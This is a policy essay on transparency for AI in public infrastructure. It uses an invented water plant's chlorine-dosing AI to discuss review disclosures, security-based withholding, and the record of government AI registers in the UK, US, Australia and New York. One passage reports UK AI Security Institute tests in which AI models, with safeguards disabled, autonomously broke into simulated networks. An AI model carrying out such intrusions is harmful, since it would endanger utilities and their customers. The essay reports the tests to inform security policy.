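The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia are a good example of independent reviews being published before a system goes into use. The company applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in March 2008 for a licence to build and run them. The NRC's staff examined the design, sent the company written questions, and published their final safety evaluation in August 2011. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a separate panel of experts, also reviewed the application and published its advice. In February 2012 the commissioners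 approved the licence by four votes to one. The chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against it because the licence didn't bind the company to make safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident before the reactors started. The NRC published his dissent with its decision. The first reactor entered commercial service in July 2023, so the public could read the staff's evaluation almost 12 years beforehand.

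Much of this can be copied in reviews of AI systems. Written questions and answers take little effort to publish, and a dissent takes even less. The NRC also publishes unresolved issues. Its 2020 evaluation of a small reactor designed by the company NuScale left three issues open, including whether the steam generator's tubes would withstand certain oscillations in flow. Anyone applying to build the reactor would have to settle them. A water utility could similarly approve its AI for use in ordinary weather and leave its use during storms unresolved.

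The NRC's rule for changes may be the most useful part. A plant's owner can make many changes without asking first, but needs approval if a change would more than minimally increase the chance of an accident or make a new kind of accident possible. The utility could use a similar rule for software. It could install a new version with a short notice if that version passed the same published tests, under the same dose limits. A new review would be needed if the version read a new sensor or controlled a new valve.

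Much of the rest of the nuclear review process would work poorly for AI. Nuclear reviewers have agreed limits to check against, such as a maximum temperature of 2,200°F for the metal around the fuel in certain accidents. AI has few such limits, so two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same test results were good enough. The Vogtle evaluation also took 41 months. If a supplier releases a new version every eight months, it would release five in that time, and the review would describe software that nobody was running. A 2025 executive order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, but the supplier would still release two versions in that time.

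The cost of a review like the one used in nuclear licensing would be far too high for most water plants. NuScale said its application to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took more than $500 million and two million hours of work. Reviewers would also be hard to find. The NRC has a large permanent staff of specialists, but no country has an equivalent for AI in public services.

AIGS Canada's more specific proposal, a mandatory *safety case*, avoids some of these problems. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. The utility would have to explain why its own controller is safe with its own pipes, and a reviewer could challenge each step without waiting for agreement on a general standard for AI. But people who write an argument for safety tend to look for evidence that supports it. A safety case without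 an independent critic could easily be worse than a plain table of test results, because it would be more persuasive.

### What a published review should contain

A useful review could be only a few pages long. It should contain at least:

- the reviewers' names and employers, who chose them and what they were paid
- the software version, the dates, and whether the reviewers ran tests, watched them or only read the results
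- anything they asked for and didn't receive
- every major objection, in the reviewers' own words
- the agency's answer to each objection, with a date for anything it promises
- the objections that remain unresolved, and the name of the official who accepted the risk anyway
- the changes that would require a new review

The Canadian guide covers most of this in some form. The main additions are the missing evidence and a required answer to each objection. If security or a contract means the agency can publish only a summary, the reviewers should sign it so that the agency can't quietly soften what they wrote.

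For the invented plant, the part on objections might look like this:

| Reviewer's objection | Utility's answer | Status at launch |
|---|---|---|
| At night an operator needs 60 minutes to take over, but water reaches the first customer in 45 | The pump controller now switches to a fixed formula and closes the valve automatically | Resolved. The reviewer watched a night drill that took six minutes |
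| Nobody has tested a sensor fault during a storm | Operators will set the dose during storms until the utility has run 60 simulated trials | Open, with results due by 1 March |
| The river can turn cloudy before anyone declares a storm, so the AI may still be in control when the danger begins | The cloudiness limit will switch the AI off in time | Unresolved. The reviewer thinks the limit is too high, and the operations director has accepted the risk |

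The reviewer could be wrong about the third objection, and the utility is allowed to launch without the reviewer's agreement. But a council member who reads that row knows which number to ask about, and the operations director has good reason to recheck the limit before signing.

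## What may be withheld for security

A published review of the hypothetical water plant would show its weakest points to attackers as well as to the city council, so the utility can reasonably withhold some facts. To decide which ones, it has to work out who could use each fact and for what purpose.

### The case for secrecy

Someone who wanted to damage a city's water supply could save weeks of work with a diagram of the plant's computer network, a list of its alarm thresholds and an account of the known faults the utility hasn't fixed.

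Such details are otherwise hard to get. After the September 11 attacks, two US government mapping agencies asked RAND, a research organisation, how much public maps and images could help terrorists. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) concluded that attackers can easily find a target's location but have much more trouble learning its internal layout, vulnerabilities and current security practices.

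There is also direct evidence that disclosure can help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on software flaws after full and more limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the possible targets, and raised the risk of a first attack. This is a strong reason not to publish an unfixed flaw, but a much weaker reason to withhold an error rate, which doesn't show anyone how to break in.

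AI has strengthened the case for secrecy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help in every run they completed. An older model never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AISI had spent five months building the network, but that the median run by the newer of the two OpenAI models took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

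The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test also used a company network rather than a waterworks. But *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported that an Anthropic model had already completed AISI's simulation of an industrial control system in three of ten attempts, and many real utilities probably have weaker defences than AISI's network.

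Obscurity used to give small utilities some protection, because few skilled people would spend weeks attacking one. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, a criminal can try many utilities and have AI read everything each one has published. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). One of its senior officials also thinks attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

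### Why secrecy often fails

Secrecy also hides defects from people who would fix them, and attackers may find those defects anyway. Security experts have distrusted secrecy since the 19th century. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) traces this distrust to Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy steals it.

Until recently the principle rested mostly on experience. Park and Park (2026) tested it with game theory in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*. In their model, some hackers report the flaws they find and others exploit them. Each hacker chooses which system to examine, and closed systems are harder to examine than open ones. Park and Park proved that, given enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one.

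To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that finding a flaw in the plant's software is worth $2,000 to an honest researcher, in reputation and perhaps a reward, and $50,000 to a criminal who can extort the utility. If secrecy raises the cost of looking from nothing to $5,000, it deters the researcher, who would have told the utility about the flaw, but not the criminal.

The proof depends on assumptions that may not hold for a single water plant. One is that a substantial number of people might examine the system. If an average of five people do, the chance that nobody does is below 1%. If the average is 0.5, which seems high for one town's dosing controller, the chance is about 61%. With so few honest researchers looking, deterring the only criminal could matter more than attracting help. The model also counts a system as open partly because its owner promises not to sue researchers,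 or pays them. A utility that publishes its documents but threatens anyone who reports a flaw takes on the risks of openness without getting much of the benefit.

The argument for openness is much stronger for software that a supplier sells to hundreds of plants than for the wiring of one plant. Many people have a reason to examine the software, and a single fix protects every customer.

Recent attacks also suggest that a lack of secrecy is not utilities' main problem. The NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, but found that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Defenders are also using AI to find flaws, and the NCSC's head said that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in one update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks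 in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Even AISI's result partly supports the case for disclosure. The models found routes that AISI hadn't planted, so a utility can't rely on attackers not knowing its network. Hiding the network diagram might delay an attacker using such models by only a few hours.

### Which details are worth hiding

Each side is right about some kinds of information. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) sorts disclosures into four cases by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The table applies these cases to the invented plant.

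| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | The plant's address: publishing it hardly matters | Test results and takeover times: publish |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | The positions of sensors: keep secret | An unfixed flaw in software that other plants use: tell the supplier and those plants privately |

A utility can easily mishandle an unfixed flaw, either by keeping it secret, which leaves other cities exposed, or by posting it online, which alerts criminals before anyone has a fix.

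Secrecy also protects some defences for longer than others. Swire, a law professor and former privacy counsellor to the Clinton administration, gave two examples in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*. A pit hidden under leaves may catch the first trespasser, but everyone who hears about it will step around it. A hidden camera can stay secret for longer, because a trespasser can come and go many times without learning that it is there.

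Secrecy gives most of a network's defences little lasting protection, because an attacker can probe them repeatedly and learn from each failure. AI makes each attempt easier. Attackers learn less by probing the methods a utility uses to spot intruders, so those methods are among the best things to keep secret.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes research on when states should publish information that terrorists could use. The answer depended on how likely the terrorists were to know the information already, and on whether the government could use openness to find and fix weaknesses. A utility that can fix its flaws within a week benefits more from publishing them than one with no engineer free to act on reports.

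Agencies left to decide for themselves may still choose badly. Swire argued that government agencies have strong incentives to keep more secret than is good for society, because they face no market test. People may blame officials for an attack if they published too much, but hardly anyone will blame them when secrecy keeps outsiders from knowing what to ask.

### What the rules allow

Under OMB's guidance for the 2025 inventory, a US federal agency may leave out an AI use only if publishing it would conflict with law or government-wide policy, such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If only some details are sensitive, the agency must remove those and publish the rest. It may not withhold an entry to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or mistakes, or to avoid embarrassment. It also may not withhold one just because the public never deals with the system directly, which matters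 for infrastructure because customers rarely see the software that runs it.

The agency must still report a withheld use to OMB. The guidance doesn't require the agency to tell the public how many entries it has withheld. But it must publish how many of its AI uses have a waiver, including withheld uses, and how many requirements it waived for each. An outsider could therefore learn that a secret system lacks two required safeguards, but not what the system does.

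Defence, intelligence and national security uses are mostly outside the inventory, but the Defense Department still has to publish summaries of its waivers. If an army base used AI to run its water plant, the public might first learn of it from the summary of a waiver that let the base skip a safeguard.

Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence* criticised the Biden administration for favouring secrecy too heavily, since its exemptions covered some of the most dangerous uses of AI, including choosing whom to kill. The present exemptions are similarly broad, and they make more sense for a missile system than for a military base's drinking water system, which differs little from a city's.

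Under a separate US law for energy, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can designate specific engineering, vulnerability or detailed design information as critical energy infrastructure information if it could help someone plan an attack. Federal, state and local bodies then can't release it under freedom of information laws. The category excludes information that only gives a facility's general location. A designation expires after five years unless officials renew it. The commission can share the information with people who have a legitimate need and sign a confidentiality agreement.

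These limits are sensible, and the expiry date is especially useful because it makes someone reconsider whether the information should stay secret. A power company could still hide an AI's failure rate by calling it a "vulnerability". That would stretch the term, since a failure rate doesn't explain how to attack the system, but a cautious official might not object.

The energy rules don't cover the hypothetical water plant. A different federal law requires utilities of its size to assess their own risks, including the security of their automated systems, and to certify to the EPA that they have done so. They don't have to submit the assessment itself, so the public can know that it was done but not whether it was done well.

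UK government bodies describe algorithmic tools that affect the public on a form called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Under the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), officials should publish whatever they would release if somebody requested the full record under freedom of information law. If a detail is sensitive, they should usually make it vaguer before they consider removing it, for example by giving the type of data a tool uses but not the exact source. If they remove a whole field, the policy recommends writing "EXEMPT" there with a reason.

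The policy gives two examples of such a reason, and only one is worth copying. That example is an explanation that the details could help people evade the tool, with a citation to the relevant section of the law. The other is just "National security", which an outsider can't assess.

The UK government's earlier guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), calls obscurity "a weak cyber security defence". It adds that if the facts on the form would expose a tool to attack, the tool very likely has vulnerabilities that need fixing anyway. It also recommends completing the form even when an agency can't publish any of it. The exemptions may seldom apply to infrastructure, though, because the 2024 policy lists tools that predict energy grid, road and rail use as outside the mandatory scheme, on the grounds that they don't make decisions about individuals.

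The EU's AI Act takes a blunter approach. Article 49 requires suppliers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database that the public can search. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a secure section that the public can't see. Suppliers register critical infrastructure systems at national level instead, and the article doesn't state whether the national registers must be public.

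Article 49 treats every fact about an infrastructure system as equally sensitive. A city's residents might be unable to look up even the purpose of the AI in their waterworks, although knowing it would help an attacker very little. The city can still publish its own disclosure, but a reluctant official can use the article as an excuse not to.

An agency writing its own policy could combine the American ban on withholding information to avoid embarrassment, the British preference for publishing vaguer wording instead of leaving a blank, and the energy rules' expiry date for withholding.

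### Deciding field by field

The utility should consider each item in its disclosure separately. The first two steps come from filters that Baker and colleagues at RAND designed for maps.

1. Ask whether the item would help someone choose the plant as a target or plan an attack on it. If not, publish it.
2. If it would help, ask whether an attacker could easily get it elsewhere, such as from a contract notice or by looking through the fence. If so, publish it, because withholding it would mostly inconvenience everyone else.
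3. If an attacker couldn't get it elsewhere, look for a summary that still lets a reader judge the danger, and publish that.
4. If no summary would do, give the item to a *cleared reviewer*, meaning an expert whom the utility has vetted and who has signed a confidentiality agreement. Publish the reviewer's conclusion.
5. Withhold an item from everyone outside only if nobody needs it to judge whether the system is safe.

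Whenever the utility withholds anything under the last three steps, it should publish its reason and a date for reconsidering.

The second step may allow more disclosure than officials expect. Of the 629 federal datasets that Baker and colleagues at RAND examined, fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1%, or six at most, were both useful and hard to find elsewhere, and none was essential to an attack. The study dates from 2004 and covers maps, and AI can now gather scattered facts far more quickly than a person could then. That probably increases the number of records useful to an attacker, but it also makes the same facts easier to find elsewhere.

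The case for withholding some of the most valuable disclosures would fail at the first step. For example, disclosing that SMART had no connection to controllers' two main systems would have told an attacker only that SMART was not a way into them.

### Eight items from the invented plant

| Item | Decision | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Publish | The AI sets the chlorine dose and has no connection to filters or valves |
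| Supplier | Publish | The company's name and the version of the AI |
| Failure rate | Publish | The full table of test results |
| Known weaknesses | Publish, but delay any that a person could exploit until the utility has fixed them | Weaknesses that weather or wear can trigger, and the number of others still open |
| Alarm thresholds | Publish in summary | The kinds of fault that set off an alarm, and the slowest detection in tests |
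| Sensor locations and network layout | Give to a cleared reviewer | The reviewer's conclusion and the date of the check |
| Fallback staffing | Publish in summary | The slowest takeover at any hour, by day and by night |
| Passwords and remote-access details | Withhold | Whether remote access exists, and when someone last tested its security |

An attacker could use the supplier's name to look up known flaws or write a convincing fake email. But most cities announce who won a contract, so withholding the name would achieve little. The utility can reduce the threat from fake emails by giving a team's address for enquiries, as the British guidance suggests, while still naming the official who accepted the risk.

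Publishing the failure rate is safer than it sounds. The AI failed in two of 40 replayed storms, but an attacker can't cause a storm. An attacker could wait for one, but by then operators would be setting the dose instead of the AI.

Known weaknesses are the hardest item. The AI's tendency to underdose when cloudiness rises quickly has a natural cause, and hydrologists and the state's drinking-water inspector are among the people who can help with it. But someone inside the network might be able to imitate the stuck chlorine sensor, so the utility should fix that weakness before it publishes the results. If a weakness is so serious that the utility doesn't dare publish it, the utility should probably delay the launch, and then it needs to keep the weakness secret only until it is repaired.

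It is harder to decide how much to publish about fallback staffing. The full fallback table shows that no trained staff are at the plant overnight, which could help a burglar, though one could argue for publishing it all because anyone who drives past the empty car park can see the same thing. But customers mainly need to know whether the plant can take over before bad water reaches them, and the takeover times are enough to show that. Now that ordinary automation takes over first, the utility can publish a night-time figure of six minutes. It can give the staff rota and the on-call operator's telephone number to the reviewer instead.

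For the sensor locations, the public notice could read:

> We are withholding sensor locations and the network layout because they would help someone plan an attack and are not available elsewhere. The state's drinking-water inspector and our outside reviewer examined them in full on 12 February. The operations director will reconsider this decision by 12 February next year, or sooner if we redesign the network.

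An outsider can check most of that notice by asking the inspector. "Withheld for security reasons" gives a reader nobody to ask.

Before publishing, one person should read the whole disclosure as an attacker would, because facts that are harmless separately can expose a weakness when combined. For example, the maker of a pump, the date of a software update and the name of a maintenance contractor might each pass step 1, but together they could help an attacker find a way into the system.

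A utility with more money could test this directly by hiring a security firm to attack a copy of its network, using the published documents in only half of the attempts. At the median cost in AISI's test, the AI for 12 attempts of each kind would cost about $4,000, although building a realistic copy would cost far more. If the attempts with the documents succeeded much more often, the utility would know that it had to remove something from them. If both kinds succeeded every time, the network's weak defenses would be a much bigger problem than the disclosure.

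## Where disclosures are published, and what registers have achieved

After the hypothetical water utility removes the details that would help an attacker, it has to publish the rest of its disclosure where people will find it. Hardly anyone would look on the utility's own website unless they already knew about the AI. A public register should solve that problem, because readers can browse it and discover systems they had never heard of.

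Several governments have run registers for long enough that outsiders can check the results. There are four separate outcomes to check: whether a record exists, whether it is informative, whether anyone reads it, and whether it changes a decision. Most of the published evidence is about the first two. There is much less about who reads the records, and almost none about their effect on decisions.

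### How the registers compare

British government bodies publish their Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard records in one searchable collection on GOV.UK. According to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), central government must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly with the public or significantly influences decisions that affect them. *Algorithmic transparency recording standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to take part.

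In the United States, each federal agency posts a spreadsheet of its AI uses on its own website once a year, and OMB combines them. Most national agencies in Australia must publish a general statement about how they use AI, but the country has no public register of individual systems. New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools under a 2021 law, and the city publishes the results every year, most recently in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

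| | United Kingdom | United States | Australia | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Government policy, binding on central government | Law and OMB's instructions | Government policy, with no penalty | City law |
| Timing | Can appear before launch | Yearly, including systems still in development | Not tied to any launch | Yearly, after first use |
| Fields about failure | Performance and risks | Nine risk questions, only for deployed high-impact uses | Monitoring, in general terms | None |
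| Number | About 125 records by April 2026 | 3,611 uses for 2025 | 110 statements found | 86 tools for 2025 |
| Completeness | Covers the tools that departments identified | Most deployed high-impact entries lack some required answers | 30 more bodies may owe a statement | 39 of 58 agencies reported no tools |
| Evidence of use | A government evaluation with no published results | Analysis by journalists and researchers | One university study | Four public feedback sessions |

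New York City's report always appears after agencies have started using the tools it lists. The city's environmental protection department began using FloodVision, which checks road-camera footage for floods, in September 2025, and the public entry followed in March 2026. The US federal inventory can list a tool before it is used, but OMB only encourages agencies to update it between annual deadlines. The FAA announced its contract for SMART in June 2026 and launched the tool in September. A project that moves this fast could start and go live between two inventories. The British collection, *Algorithmic transparency records*, has a "Pre-deployment" label, so an agency can choose to publish a record before it starts using a tool.

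### How many records exist, and how many are missing

The UK first published its standard in November 2021. Six records appeared in the first two and a half years, and another 53 in the next 12 months, bringing the total to 59 by May 2025.

The government then made the standard mandatory for departments, in phases that began in March 2024. An article on the OECD's AI website, *Designing transparency for government AI*, reported a total of 125 records by April 2026, which means about six a month had appeared since May 2025. An undated private count, Tesseract's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, found 136 records from 73 public bodies. The mandate clearly increased the number of records, although it took most of a year to have much effect.

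The Government Digital Service also reports meeting a target to publish, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. This was an achievement, but departments drew up the list themselves, so a tool they overlooked wouldn't count as missing. The target also left out the public bodies attached to departments, which run many of the operational services. One of them, the Environment Agency, operates the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods.

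#### Counting the systems first

A register's completeness is easier to judge if someone other than its owner counts the systems. In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they had, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of these, or roughly 22, were in the Dutch government's public algorithm register.

That figure makes the register look worse than it was, since some of the systems were still experiments and no law required the organisations to list them. But the auditors also found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, so a compulsory register would have included very little information about the dangers of those systems.

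In Chile, researchers at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez compile a repository of the algorithms that public bodies use, drawing on public sources and information requests. An agency can't keep a system out by failing to fill in a form, and the researchers have no reason to make the agency look good. But they can't compel anyone to answer, and they can list only systems that have left some public trace. They may therefore miss an AI system that a water company has connected to a pump without announcing it.

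#### The Australian search

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether an ordinary person could find the statements that Australian agencies had to publish by February 2025. Starting six months after the deadline, they first ran repeated Google searches of government websites, as a technically skilled member of the public might. Then, using a list of government bodies from the information commissioner's office, they matched 198 of the bodies to websites and searched each site, first with software and then by hand.

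They needed that list because the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which is responsible for the policy, had not published one. It had also not published links to the statements, although agencies were supposed to send it those links. Very few statements were in a site-wide menu, where the official standard recommends putting them.

After the researchers published early results in October 2025, the DTA shared its own list of 92 bodies. The researchers took this to mean that the DTA considered all 92 bound by the policy and compliant with it. But the list included a preventive health agency that, according to the government's directory, had stopped operating in 2014. The researchers could find no website or statement for it.

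The final collection had 110 statements, some of them voluntary. The researchers found no statement for another 30 bodies that the policy might cover, including the Civil Aviation Safety Authority and the Reserve Bank. The DTA considers all 30 out of scope, according to the ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Australia may therefore be missing no statements or as many as 30, depending on who decides which bodies the policy covers. A public list of those bodies would resolve most of the disagreement.

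#### Why the American totals differ

The American inventory is by far the largest, but sources disagree about how fast it grew. Brookings reports that uses rose by 69% in 2025, while Government Executive puts the increase at 105%. Both count 3,611 uses in 2025, but Government Executive compares that total with 1,757 in 2024, while Brookings' figures imply about 2,133. The lower 2024 figure probably comes from an early version of that year's list, which OMB released before every agency had reported.

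Government Executive counts 56 agencies that submitted something, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. Neither source explains the difference, but the other 15 agencies may have reported that they had no AI, or listed only everyday commercial tools, which OMB now lets agencies report as a group.

Even the lower growth rate overstates how much more AI the government was using. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425, and a spokeswoman told FedScoop that this reflected changes in reporting rather than a major change in actual use. Without NASA, the total rose from about 2,115 to 3,186, or 51%. About 9% of the 2025 entries were for uses that agencies had already retired. Of the entries that give a stage, nearly 60% were pilots or systems not yet in use.

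### What a record tells a reader about failure

The British form is more detailed than the others. One of its records, the Greater Cambridge Partnership's *Smart Pedestrian Crossing Trial*, published in April 2024, describes a camera whose AI software detects people and vehicles at a signalled crossing. The crossing previously had two kinds of radar detector. One could extend the red light for traffic, up to a set maximum, while somebody was still crossing, and the other could extend the green light while vehicles were approaching. The camera replaces both, and its readings help determine when the signals change during the trial.

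If a slow walker needs 14 seconds to cross and the camera stops detecting them after eight, the lights could change as if the crossing were empty. A reader would want to know how often the camera misses people, especially in rain or darkness, and what minimum crossing time the signals keep regardless of what the camera detects.

The record contains no answer to either question. Under performance, it lists an average precision of 43.5% for the camera's underlying model on a standard collection of photographs. That figure combines how well the model finds and labels many kinds of everyday object, so it doesn't show what share of pedestrians the camera misses, and it doesn't mean that the camera misses more than half of them. Traffic engineers set the signal rules and almost certainly specify a minimum crossing time, but the record doesn't include one.

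The record doesn't describe a fallback either, so readers can't learn what the signals do if the camera stops working. It mentions remote monitoring, and the reporting of faults "if possible". The risk field only refers readers to a data protection assessment, a type of document mainly about personal information. The record covers privacy fairly well. For example, readers can learn that the supplier deletes its training footage after 30 days.

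The record also appears to contain a mistake. It lists "Identify individuals" among the things the tool was designed to do, while other fields describe anonymised footage with blurred faces. Somebody may have meant to write that the tool does *not* identify people. An error about something as sensitive as tracking pedestrians suggests that nobody checked the record closely before publishing it.

The partnership deserves some credit for publishing, since publication was mandatory only for central government. The record says an outside signals expert was to validate the tool. Adding the expert's findings would probably have answered most of these questions.

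#### Multiple-choice answers in the American inventory

The American form has 23 fields that can apply to any use, including its purpose, outputs, supplier, data and start date. It has nine more, about risk, for deployed high-impact uses. Seven of the nine are multiple-choice and one is a list of boxes to tick, so only the question about potential impacts allows an explanation. The form has no field for an error rate, a software version or the time it takes to switch to a fallback.

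Agencies often leave even these questions unanswered. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk. It counted a safeguard as missing if the agency described it as in progress, which seems fair for a system already running. But agencies had until April 2026 to put the safeguards in place, so some gaps may reflect late or unfinished work rather than work that nobody intended to do.

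The entries are also inconsistent. Two Justice Department offices listed what appears to be the same tool for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, but only one classed it as high-impact. Some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages as AI uses, occasionally several times. Sorelle Friedler, the computer scientist who worked on the earlier federal rules, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had published less detail about its safeguards for 2025 than for 2024. She thought the department might still be taking the same care, but the missing detail made her much less confident that it was.

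Such changes are hard to follow when entries have no permanent identifier. If an agency lists a "Chlorine Optimiser" one year and a "Water Quality Assistant" the next, a reader can't tell whether the agency renamed a system or replaced it, or whether a safeguard in the old entry has disappeared. The departments of Education, State, and Health and Human Services were among those that published no identifiers for 2025. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, and matched just over 1,000 of the roughly 2,133 uses from 2024.

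OMB is partly responsible for this. It requires agencies to give each use an identifier but lets them delete the identifier column from the public version. An identifier is only a label, so publishing it would take no extra work and reveal almost nothing.

#### Statements that comply without informing

Weatherall and colleagues read all 110 Australian statements. Fourteen declared that the agency used no AI. Five were too vague for the researchers to tell whether the agency used AI. The online safety regulator, for example, wrote that it "may employ AI" in various functions, which could describe current use or a plan.

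The policy requires every covered agency to appoint an accountable official, but eleven statements didn't mention one. Eight of these came from agencies that used AI. Another seven statements mentioned an official but gave no role or contact details. Fourteen statements didn't address human oversight, and half of those came from agencies that used AI.

The most instructive problem was that agencies could follow the rules and still reveal little about how they used AI. The official standard asks them to classify any use where the public may directly interact with AI, or be significantly affected by it, without human review. The Treasury stated, in nearly the same words, that it had no such use. That could mean that the public never deals with its AI, that its AI affects people only slightly, or that it affects them a great deal but a person checks the output. Nineteen of the 110 statements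 repeated or paraphrased the standard in this way.

Weatherall and colleagues recommend dividing the requirement into separate questions about interaction, impact and human involvement. They found that the most useful statements described specific systems. IP Australia, for instance, said that its tool for checking trade marks was fully automated and dealt directly with the public. A general statement about an agency is much less useful for infrastructure, because a city could truthfully write that people oversee most of its AI even if nobody oversees the system that controls chemical dosing in its water supply.

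New York's report describes individual tools and now labels each one's autonomy. But the label can mislead without the description beside it. FloodVision is labeled "fully autonomous", yet it only supplies information that helps staff confirm where flooding occurs. Software that opened and closed floodgates by itself could get the same label. A better field would list the equipment the AI can control.

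### Who reads the records

Few people are likely to read a register. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of British attitudes, found that people wanted the information to be available, probably on a website, but that few would know to look for it. They expected experts such as journalists and researchers to examine it and raise any concerns. The study concluded that publication alone was unlikely to substantially affect public knowledge or trust.

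In the United States, experts have done what those participants expected. FedScoop's reporters compare new inventories with old ones, and Brookings' analysis showed that answers about risk were missing. They can do this because agencies must publish the data in a form that software can read, and OMB then combines it into one file. In Australia, Weatherall and colleagues had to write their own search software and check websites by hand before they could read the disclosures.

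New York has looked for readers more actively. It held four feedback sessions at public libraries in Queens in the summer of 2025. Each had 10 to 30 people, so the city heard from at most 120 people out of more than eight million. Those who came may not have read the earlier reports and were presumably more interested in the subject than most New Yorkers. Still, governments rarely ask residents in person what they want from such a report.

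The UK's Government Digital Service says that in March 2026 it analysed published records to evaluate how well they increased public understanding of government algorithms and trust in their use. The results do not appear to be public, and the UK government's *Roadmap quarterly report* (2026) for that quarter doesn't mention the evaluation.

The method is also a poor fit for the question. Analysts can tell from a record whether its language is clear or its fields are complete, but not whether reading it makes anybody trust the government more. To learn that, they would have to ask people, ideally after showing the record to only some of them. Trust may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a record that truthfully described a dangerous crossing ought to reduce it.

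None of the governments seems to publish how many people open each record, which is the simplest evidence of public use. Page views wouldn't show that readers understood a record, but a record with no views in a year has not informed the public.

### Whether a record has changed a decision

The clearest documented changes are to the registers themselves. New York asked agencies for more detail about data and suppliers after the sessions in Queens. It also added questions about each tool's autonomy, how often the agency uses it, and where people can read more.

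In November 2024 The Guardian reported that no Whitehall department had registered an AI system since the British government announced that registration would become mandatory. The government published a batch of records the next month. Officials may already have been preparing them, but because the register was public, journalists could easily report that it was nearly empty, which gave ministers a reason to publish records sooner.

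These effects are useful, but they don't show that any AI system became safer. There seems to be no well-documented case of an entry in these registers causing an agency to change or stop an operational system. Undocumented cases may exist, since an agency that fixes a system because of an awkward question has little reason to announce it.

The better-documented changes to systems came from lawsuits over missing information. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine records from different agencies and identify people who might be committing welfare fraud. In February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because the government had revealed too little for anyone to check how the system worked. The government stopped using SyRI. In 2017, a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim about secret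 software that rated their performance, because they had no way to verify their scores. The school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify.

Secrecy hurt the agencies in both cases, and an earlier, fuller disclosure might have exposed the problems before anyone was harmed. But people harmed by AI in infrastructure are much less likely to discover the cause and sue. A teacher who loses a job knows about it and has a reason to sue, but a water customer isn't told about each chlorine dose, and someone with a stomach illness has no obvious reason to suspect the plant's software.

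People can sometimes discover a problem from the results, without a record. In August 2020, England's exam regulator used an algorithm to estimate grades for students whose exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. The article on the OECD's website lists this among the cases that opacity made worse. The government abandoned the algorithm's grades four days after students received them, because hundreds of thousands of families could compare them with teachers' predictions. An infrastructure system may show no comparable sign of a problem until it fails.

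The strongest evidence that publication can change how a service runs is Baker, Bennear and Olmstead's (2023) nationwide study of American drinking-water reports. Nobody appears to have done a similar study of an AI register. The UK's phased introduction could make one possible, because researchers could compare departments that had to publish early with public bodies that came later. They would need to know how many tools each had withdrawn or altered before launch, which the register doesn't record.

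### How few records concern infrastructure

Almost none of the records in these registers describe AI that runs a physical service. The clearest exception is the Cambridge crossing, which was a trial. Another British record covers the supercomputer that the Met Office uses for weather forecasts. Many operational services rely on those forecasts, but the supercomputer doesn't run the services. Published accounts of the federal inventory don't identify any AI that controls infrastructure.

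New York's environmental protection department supplies the city's drinking water, so its entries are a good place to look. It reported five tools for 2025:

- a cybersecurity tool that looks for unusual activity on the department's computers
- FloodVision
- Google Gemini, which it used once to help make an icon for an app
- Microsoft Copilot, for drafting social media posts and translating material
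- cameras that detect noisy vehicles

None of the listed tools controls the water supply. The list may still be complete, since the department may well have no AI that does. But the forms for the app icon and FloodVision have the same headings, which don't help readers tell which tools could hurt someone.

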